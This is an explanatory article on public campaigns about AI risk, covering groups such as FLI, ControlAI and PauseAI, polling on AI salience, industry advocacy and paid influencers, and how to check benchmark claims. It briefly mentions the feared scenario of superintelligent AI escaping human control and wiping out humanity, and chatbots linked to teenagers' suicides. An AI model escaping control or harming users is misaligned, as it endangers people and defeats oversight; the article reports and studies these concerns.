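# Public awareness campaigns about AI risk and how they answer the AI industry's account of progress

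## AI risk campaigns: who runs them and what they try to change

An AI risk campaign is an organised effort to change what people know, think and do about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Most campaigners work for non-profits. Some warn of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Others campaign on near-term harms, which have already begun or which people expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children or biased decisions by automated systems. Both groups compete for attention with AI companies and their political allies, who give the public their own account of where the technology is going and what harm a slowdown would do.

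The campaigns face well-funded opposition from several super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that these committees call the campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, an AI company whose early investors included the movement's biggest donors. Anthropic replies that good governance means more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The industry is also divided. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that by October 2026 leaders of companies that build the most advanced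 models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump was resisting one because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

### Awareness, concern, salience and mobilisation

Saying that a campaign "raised awareness" can mean four different things. Awareness, in the strict sense, is whether a person has heard of a risk and can name it. Concern is how worried they say they are when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems they think most important. Mobilisation means moving people from opinion to action, such as signing a petition, writing to a lawmaker or joining a protest.

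A campaign that measured only awareness and concern would count some voters as successes even though their senators have no way of knowing what they think. For example, a bookkeeper in Ohio might remember the gist of a video in which a researcher warned that machines cleverer than people could escape human control. She would sincerely tell a pollster that she is very worried. Asked which problem matters most to the country, however, she would name the price of groceries, and AI would not be among her first ten answers. She votes on groceries and health insurance, and has never written to her senator about anything.

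The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He brought up the film *Terminator* without any campaign prompting him, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### The main groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the broadest programme. It was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), which also describes it, in a press officer's account, as the oldest and largest AI think tank in the world. FLI writes open letters, commissions polls, assembles coalitions, buys advertising and pays for videos. It has funded 30 media projects since launching a programme for them last year. Its subjects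 range from chatbots that harm children to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

ControlAI, a British non-profit founded in October 2023, campaigned against deepfakes in its first year. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence, and it wants an international ban on developing such systems. It counts it as a failure if staff spend their time on job loss or AI ethics. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the organisation's method to a sales funnel. Staff brief a lawmaker in person, ask the lawmaker to support a public statement, and later count how many of those they briefed speak about extinction risk in public. By its own count, ControlAI has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers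 and won 120 supporters, most of them in the UK. In Canada, a single employee with no background in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

PauseAI organises volunteers to campaign for a pause in the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, eventually secured by a binding treaty. Its groups in more than 15 countries hold protests and lobby their own politicians. It is small, with about $600,000 in funding since 2023 and about 300 people at its biggest march, in London. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

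Two research organisations matter here mainly for one publication each. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the 2023 extinction statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI and has since turned to public argument. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Miotti and his co-authors admire both works but note that nobody can publish such a book every week.

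The Seismic Foundation is a newer group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety and study public opinion. Awkwardly for its allies, it found that people asked about possible problems with AI ranked extinction risk last, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

Many other groups start from those worries. Some were founded by parents who blame chatbots for a child's death, and trade unions campaign about AI's effects on work. These groups generally don't object to people who worry about extinction, but critics from the field of AI ethics do. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, studies harms that companies cause now and regards talk of extinction as a distraction from them. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, made a more political complaint to The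 Philadelphia Inquirer. She said that heavy funding on both sides, the industry's and the campaigners', has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to fight, when the effects on civil rights need more attention.

The same newspaper also reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, though it cites no survey to support "most". Researchers who think today's systems pose no such danger may still want governments to prepare for later ones. But a campaign that tells people the end is near goes beyond what most of the field would endorse.

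### From persuading elites to persuading the public

For about a decade, the groups focused on extinction risk addressed a small audience. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and people whose training they funded took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

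The two open statements of 2023 belong mostly to that period, although they were widely reported. In March FLI published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Within days, Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined future machines and ignored the exploitation of workers and concentration of power already happening. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement committed them to no policy, which must have made it easier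 to sign.

Miotti and colleagues credit the statement with making worry about AI's threat to humanity respectable, and note that no group has since persuaded the heads of all the top companies to sign anything as candid. But most of the lawmakers they met had never heard of it, and those who learned of it were unimpressed that people who feared for the whole human race had signed only one statement. Miotti and colleagues are asking donors to pay for a sustained campaign, so they have reason to play down one-off statements. Still, they held more than 300 meetings, enough to give a fair sample of what lawmakers know.

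FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed again, joined by the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this time.

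The groups also began to pay for mass attention. In 2025 ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, and in February 2026 FLI started an advertising campaign on which it said it might spend up to $8 million. In March FLI and its partners published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles on human control, concentrated power, the protection of children and relationships, personal liberty and the accountability of companies. A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe is among them, but a reader has to pass a good many more familiar demands to find it. The endorsements that the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) prints below its results include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. (The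 list also takes in a sports-photography website and enters several names twice, so its length is a poor guide to its weight.)

Both ControlAI and Hickok's Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the declaration. This is a little surprising, since ControlAI holds that vague public dislike of AI is not enough and sometimes does harm, and Hickok thinks the contest over AI safety has pushed civil rights aside. But signatories to such a broad declaration can disagree about which danger comes first, and some of the new allies do not share the movement's worst fears.

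### How public concern is supposed to change policy

Campaigners call the steps that lead from their work to their goal a theory of change. Most of these campaigns share the same basic one, in which public concern makes AI risk a prominent political issue, which pressures lawmakers to regulate or ban. Miotti and colleagues give the fullest version. They argue that an international ban would have to come from the branches of government that negotiate treaties, where officials rarely take a bold position on their own. These officials respond to news, colleagues, family, questions from the legislature, polls and the next election. A ban becomes a priority if enough of these influences favor it, but officials ignore demand that comes from one small faction.

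Even allied campaigns disagree about which step between public awareness and political action is weakest. ControlAI thinks it is awareness, because most politicians have never heard the case in plain words and many accept it after one honest conversation. PauseAI doubts that a conversation is enough. A lawmaker may believe a briefing and still do nothing, since none of her voters have asked her to act and a growing industry is asking her not to. ControlAI's own figures give some support to PauseAI's view, or at least show that far fewer people act than sign up. It has 180,000 email subscribers, but about 30,000 supporters have contacted a lawmaker and roughly 2,000 have agreed to give the cause five minutes a week.

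Miotti and his co-authors put their chance of winning a ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, though they say these estimates are mostly gut feeling. Their list of barriers is more useful than the odds. For example, the issue would have to become one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries.

Public concern about AI is already high. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern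 about jobs is rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. FLI's own poll, of 1,004 likely voters in February, found a larger majority, with 80% preferring human control and accountability and 10% preferring fast development under light rules. But its respondents chose between two bundles of ideas, one of which included protecting children and privacy, so the AP-NORC figures are safer to rely on. None of these figures measure concern about extinction specifically, since a person who wants AI "under human control" may be thinking of a chatbot or a hiring program.

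How important voters say AI is depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November congressional elections. That put it eleventh of sixteen issues, far behind the economy at 84% but just ahead of the size of government and climate policy. Respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, whereas questions that force a choice leave much less room for AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving the remainder for all other issues. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely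 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Ruth could easily call AI very important to her vote, as Pew's 44% did, even though it would not be the main thing driving it.

Campaigners can reasonably reply that an issue tied to AI can move votes when it concerns a particular place, as with data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. On the same election day, voters in 41 local contests decided on measures about building data centres, and the side opposed to building won 40. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most crucial one. Most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose having a data centre nearby.

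However, they were moved mostly by concerns other than the behaviour of AI systems. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents cited environmental damage, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general. The researchers think the result gives Democrats an electoral reason to regulate AI, and it may. It is less clear whether it gives anyone a reason to ban superintelligence, and on ControlAI's reasoning, anger about water and electricity is the sort of unfocused dislike that leads to half-measures.

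Lawmakers also have to notice. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6% (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The survey took place seven months before the votes on data centres, and some staffers would presumably answer differently now.

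## Checking what AI companies say about progress

AI companies spent years telling lawmakers where the technology was heading before campaigners began to brief them. The companies and their allies repeatedly make four claims. Each has a strong version and a weak one, and a campaign that has prepared only for the weak one will do badly against a competent opponent.

### The four main claims

According to the inevitability claim, AI development will continue whatever the public or governments decide. The best case for it is practical. Researchers have published much of the method, anyone with enough money can buy chips and electricity, and companies in several countries know how to combine them. If one laboratory stopped, its staff and customers would go to another. People should therefore argue about how to build advanced AI, since arguing about whether to build it wastes time. Sam Altman,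 the head of OpenAI, put this more grandly in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that the path to that age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". (The last item on his list is a choice, which sits oddly with inevitability.)

The race claim is that slowing down would give a rival, usually China, a decisive advantage. Advanced AI could matter enormously to armies and economies, and American law does not bind laboratories in China. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. If the two countries are close in AI development, even a short pause might be hard to make up.

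AI companies also expect benefits soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. If he is even partly right, more people will die waiting for treatments with each year of delay. Campaigners should count those deaths when they argue for delay, but they don't always do so.

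The last claim is that regulation slows innovation. Lawmakers work slowly and the technology changes within months, so a rule may be out of date before it takes effect. A start-up cannot pay lawyers to keep up with fifty sets of state rules, whereas Google can. Someone who argues this way may sincerely want a federal law.

The claims are more persuasive together, because a listener who doubts that AI will cure diseases may still fear China. But they are separate claims, so someone can expect AI to cure most cancers and still want the government to inspect AI companies' laboratories.

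### How researchers traced the claims

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts for excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. The texts date from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He tagged sentences that expressed or contradicted this belief, as well as how the writers handled worries about AI. He counted the tags per thousand words, gave double weight to those he thought most central, and subtracted the total against the belief from the total in favour. A text with 10 points in favour and 5 against scores 5. To measure how one-sided a text was, he divided the smaller total by the sum of the two, which gives a third in this example. The scale runs from zero (wholly one-sided) to a half (evenly balanced).

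Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, and all 13 then justified the risks or offered ways to manage them, often with more technology. Only Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged no risks.

However, a 2023 text by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the belief. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, though Pérez-Urbina warns that a writer may have been addressing a different audience.

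His scoring is a flawed way to check claims because an executive's rebuttal of a worry about AI raises the score for excessive trust even if the rebuttal is correct. The tag for inevitability is also broad. It covers sentences that call technology an "essential" or "primary" driver of progress, so the ten texts do not all claim that nobody can stop AI.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Altman's is about a thousand words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of scientific qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. First, each man distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei, for example, objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubled human lifespan and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy.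 Second, each presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Third, each concedes some risks without changing his forecast. Finally, each describes a future that people could hardly reach without companies like his, but says almost nothing about its being a company.

This analysis seems to apply to anything an optimistic executive could write. Barkett answers that a real qualification narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei lists five things that would limit progress, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes Amodei's numbers look calculated, though a reader could fairly disagree. Barkett also says that he studied how the essays work and has no evidence about whether readers believe them.

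Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a longer history of the claim that America is racing China on AI. Around 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that required safety tests on powerful models ran a website, funded by Andreessen's firm, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in one submission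 to the Trump administration.

Companies and executives have used the claim to support many different policies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, used it to argue for more defence spending on AI. Amodei used it to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposed such controls, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since the claim can support both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, it is not much help on its own in choosing a policy.

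There is good evidence that Chinese companies are competing hard, but not that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. The government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the latest five-year plan commits only to "explore" paths to general AI. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, but Transformer also reports no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals.

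Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on the race. The article partly criticises its own funder's work, which makes it somewhat easier to trust on that point.

### What the industry advertises

Industry groups also advertise these claims to the public. The most active is Build American AI, which runs issue ads and is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that spends on elections. Build American AI is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and when it launched in October 2025 it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A month later, Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign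 for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), which draws on a CNBC report.

By February 2026, Build American AI claimed to have 500,000 "grassroots advocates" who were calling congressional offices and signing petitions (Axios, *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* used Google's and Meta's advertising records to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help "beat China" by leaving their contact details, or roughly a dollar per name. Some of the advertisements called on Congress to act, as if the group wanted more regulation, but the letter it drafted for supporters to send asked lawmakers to remove unnecessary rules.

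The people on the list are probably real, but it is unknown how many of them would do anything further. The same uncertainty applies to campaigners' own lists, including ControlAI's.

Build American AI also paid social media personalities. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation, which found that the campaign had two phases. In the first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered them money to warn about China and suggested scripts. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, gives the price as $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one script, the speaker had just learned that China might get her children's personal data.

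OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are major donors to Leading the Future, which had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. OpenAI itself told WIRED that it had given neither group money or other support, so a campaigner who posts that "OpenAI paid influencers" would be making an accusation that the company denies and the evidence does not establish.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" been paid to share articles favourable to the industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Only one of the posts both disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. This later allegation needs even more care, because payment for the other posts is only likely and people tend to drop that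 qualification when they share a story like this.

Early advertising about data centres focused on jobs. In late 2025 Meta spent about $6.4 million on television advertisements in Washington and eight state capitals, according to Techstrong IT's *Meta spends millions to rebrand data centers amid growing political backlash*. One showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000. In the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026), the California legislator Diane Papan worried that towns would commit to the industry and wonder ten years later what they had done.

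By the following summer the message had changed. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash, would spend millions on a campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group still promised American leadership in AI, but it now also praised Texas for making companies pay their own infrastructure costs. That looks like a concession to opponents of data centres. Wilkins's *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (2026), an article openly hostile to the campaign, reports an August survey in which 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Opponents won almost all of November's local votes on the subject. This doesn't prove that the advertising failed, because nobody knows how people would have voted without it.

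### Checking a claim in four steps

Campaigners can treat most industry statements, and most of their own, in the same way:

1. Split the statement into fact, forecast and value judgement. A checker can verify a fact, can ask what a forecast rests on, and can only argue about a value judgement.
2. Find the primary source, which means whoever took the measurement. A company's launch announcement is rarely that source, and a news story about the announcement never is.
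3. Check how they measured it. This includes which version of the test they used, what help the system had, what they compared the result with and who paid.
4. Write down what survives, in a sentence that both the company's engineers and its critics would accept as accurate.

Suppose an investor posts that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, so AGI will arrive within the year and Congress should stay out of the way. The score is a factual claim and the arrival of AGI is a forecast. The advice to Congress is a value judgement that would not follow even if the score and the forecast were both correct, since someone else could read the same score and conclude that Congress should act quickly.

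The primary source for the score is the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores on the same day in September, 99.9% and 62.7%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the current state of the game, carries out its moves, and controls how much of the earlier play it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the two figures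 do not show the model improving over time.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival company's model, because the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% score, which the foundation itself also reported, shows what Astra can do with good software around it. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that the test has almost no room left to show improvement, is true only when Astra is run with that software. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

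Saying that the true figure was "only" 62.7% would leave out how quickly scores rose. The best score when the test came out in March 2026 was about 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, so even 62.7% is a startling rise for six months. An accurate version of the claim would be something like "In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, up from a best score of about 0.5% in March." Neither score supports the forecast or the advice to Congress.

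Other claims are almost entirely accurate. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems, or two or three. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site QbitAI. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

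The problems changed between the two results. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The wider update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two percentages therefore come from different sets of problems, and errors in the original set may have lowered the early models' scores.

By rough arithmetic, scores on Tier 4 still rose from about a tenth to more than four fifths in 14 months, even on assumptions chosen to shrink the rise. If 42% of the original problems were faulty and the early models could not score on any of them, 29 sound problems remain, and two or three correct answers make a score of 7% to 10%. Astra's 97.6% on 43 problems is about 42 correct answers, so if it had been given seven more problems and failed every one, it would still have scored 84%. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved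 before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath, as Epoch has acknowledged, so a careful checker would want to know how Astra did on problems the company had never seen. Solving set problems with known answers is only part of what mathematicians do, since they also decide which questions are worth asking. But the main claim is still true. AI systems have gone from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them. A campaign that called this hype would be wrong, and any mathematician in the audience could point that out.

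### Critics who disagree about capability

Many of the AI industry's critics would call its account of progress hype, or would have until recently. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that all existing AI systems are specialised tools, not general-purpose in any meaningful sense, and that language models recombine their training texts statistically without regard to truth. He objects to saying that an AI system "decides" or "lies" because such words draw attention away from the company that built or bought it.

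The first part of this argument is less convincing now. A system may lack understanding in some philosophical sense and still get 42 of 43 very hard problems right, and most people will then care more about its accuracy than about whether it understands. But Rehak's point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. If an automated hiring system rejects someone unfairly, the employer should answer for it.

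Extinction-risk campaigners accept much of what the companies say about capability, including forecasts that many academics think are exaggerated, but dispute that the result will be good. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's group, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world, but MIRI expects machines smarter than people to pursue their own goals and wipe out humanity, while Andreessen expects growth and abundance. DAIR rejects both futures as a starting point and asks whom technology serves and whether a community can refuse it.

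Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three camps treat the future as largely settled, which narrows the choices that governments consider. They compare only one text from each camp, so they can show little of the variety within each. Their criticism also fits MIRI less well than Andreessen. MIRI predicts that people will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but it wants an international halt and an "off switch", which would make no sense if it thought development was unstoppable. DAIR's right to refuse harmful systems also assumes that development isn't inevitable. Both groups of critics therefore reject the inevitability claim, even if they disagree about priorities.

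The main disagreement is about what AI systems will be able to do, and evidence could help settle it. If scores on new tests level off for several years, the extinction-risk campaigners' timetable will be much harder to defend. It will be harder to call AI systems specialised tools if they start carrying out long research projects without supervision. Neither result would show whether people could keep control of a system far more capable than themselves. Extinction-risk campaigners care most about that question, and no test of today's models answers it directly.

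### Whether extinction warnings advertise the product

Critics of hype often go further and say that extinction warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, and perhaps that only a responsible firm like itself should be allowed to build it. Rehak hints at this when he suggests that business motives may help explain why people keep talking about AGI.

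Some evidence links warnings about the AI race to business interests. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project warned of danger and came with a request for billions of dollars. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay arguing that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. He may well have believed everything he wrote, and investing according to his beliefs is hardly proof of bad faith.

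If fear sold AI, however, the industry would probably use it in its advertising. The advertisements described above offer jobs, football fields and victory over China. When they do appeal to fear, the danger is that somebody else will build the technology first. Pérez-Urbina found that executives became more inclined to dismiss or minimise concerns after ChatGPT's launch, and that 18 of the 19 industry leaders he listed did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Amodei gave the fear of looking like a propagandist as a reason for having said so little about AI's benefits, which implies that he thought praise of AI would sound like advertising.

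None of this is conclusive, because companies speak to several audiences. Voters may dislike hearing that AI could kill them, while investors and ambitious engineers may find the same warning exciting. Researchers would need to measure whether warnings bring in money, customers or recruits, and neither Pérez-Urbina nor Barkett studied how readers respond.

The charge that warnings about AI risk are advertising is much weaker against people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI's long-term risks. MIRI and ControlAI want governments to ban the most advanced form of AI, which people advertising it would be unlikely to demand. Even a warning from someone who stands to profit from it may be true. Tobacco companies would have profited from persuading people that a rival's cigarettes caused cancer, but the claim would still have been true.

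One practical test is what the speaker asks for. A warning deserves suspicion if it ends in a request for subsidies, or for rules that only the speaker's company can meet. It deserves more credit if it ends in a request for binding limits on the speaker's own company, though less if nobody is likely to grant the request. The company leaders who, by October 2026, were calling for a slowdown fall somewhere in between. A slowdown would hurt their own companies to some extent, but it would also restrain their competitors, and the president had already made clear that he opposed it.

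Campaigners can still advertise for a company by accident. If one posts that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test of general intelligence, adds a frightening caption and leaves out the harness, OpenAI's most flattering number reaches a new audience for free, with an apparent critic vouching for it.

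## Choosing which risk to talk about

A campaign has to decide which danger to mention first. It can lead with extinction, as ControlAI does, because that is the outcome it most wants to prevent, and people can't demand action on a risk they haven't heard of. It can lead with near-term harms, which many people have already experienced at work or at home. Or it can combine the two, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration does, and hope that people who sign up over one will come to care about the other.

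The choice is easy for groups whose main worry is a near-term harm. A campaigner quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wanted people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives, not as this abstract tech thing over there". The choice is much harder for groups that fear extinction most, because extinction did worst at making people want to act in the two tests that compared the risks directly.

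### The Seismic message test

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling message from a small set. Each person saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four messages. The method forces people to choose, whereas someone who rates messages one at a time can give all of them eight out of ten.

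The arithmetic is simple. The 1,063 people saw 15 sets of four, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. Suppose people picked one message about jobs as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times. The simplest score is the difference divided by the number of showings:

(1,200 − 600) / 3,540 ≈ 0.17

Scores range from −1, for a message that lost every time, to 1, for one that won every time. If people picked at random, each message would win about 885 times, lose about as often, and score about zero.

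Every set has one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero, however good or bad the messages are. The scores rank the messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them would get anyone to act.

A few other details weaken the result for extinction but don't overturn it. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in their fuller results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could distort the result. One mental health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher,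 although the researchers found that the theme mattered more than the way they framed it.

The best theme may not have been among the six that Seismic tested, none of which covered politics or the environment. In a Chapman University survey from spring 2026, Americans' third-greatest fear was AI "harming the political process" and their seventh was AI hurting the economy, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Harm to the environment ranked just outside the top 18.

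Averages also hide how strongly people feel. The best message for finding volunteers might score very badly on MaxDiff because it excites two people in a hundred and bores the rest, while one that nearly everyone mildly prefers would score well and might recruit nobody. Seismic's focus groups give some reason to worry that messages about jobs have this second problem. Participants cared a great deal about losing work, but they rarely connected it to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

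### Why extinction may leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. The second is that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling, so a scenario in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate feels unrealistic to them. The third is that people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is called the self-reference effect. An AI takeover is harder to relate to than work or childhood because nobody has lived through one.

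The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it happens with AI. The first explanation fits their results badly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did noticeably better than extinction. The theme of children did too, even though it led people in focus groups to bring up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

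*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, raises the same problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a film that succeeded in moving the public. They explain that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That may reconcile the film's success with the self-reference explanation, but the film must have reminded its audience of death fairly often.

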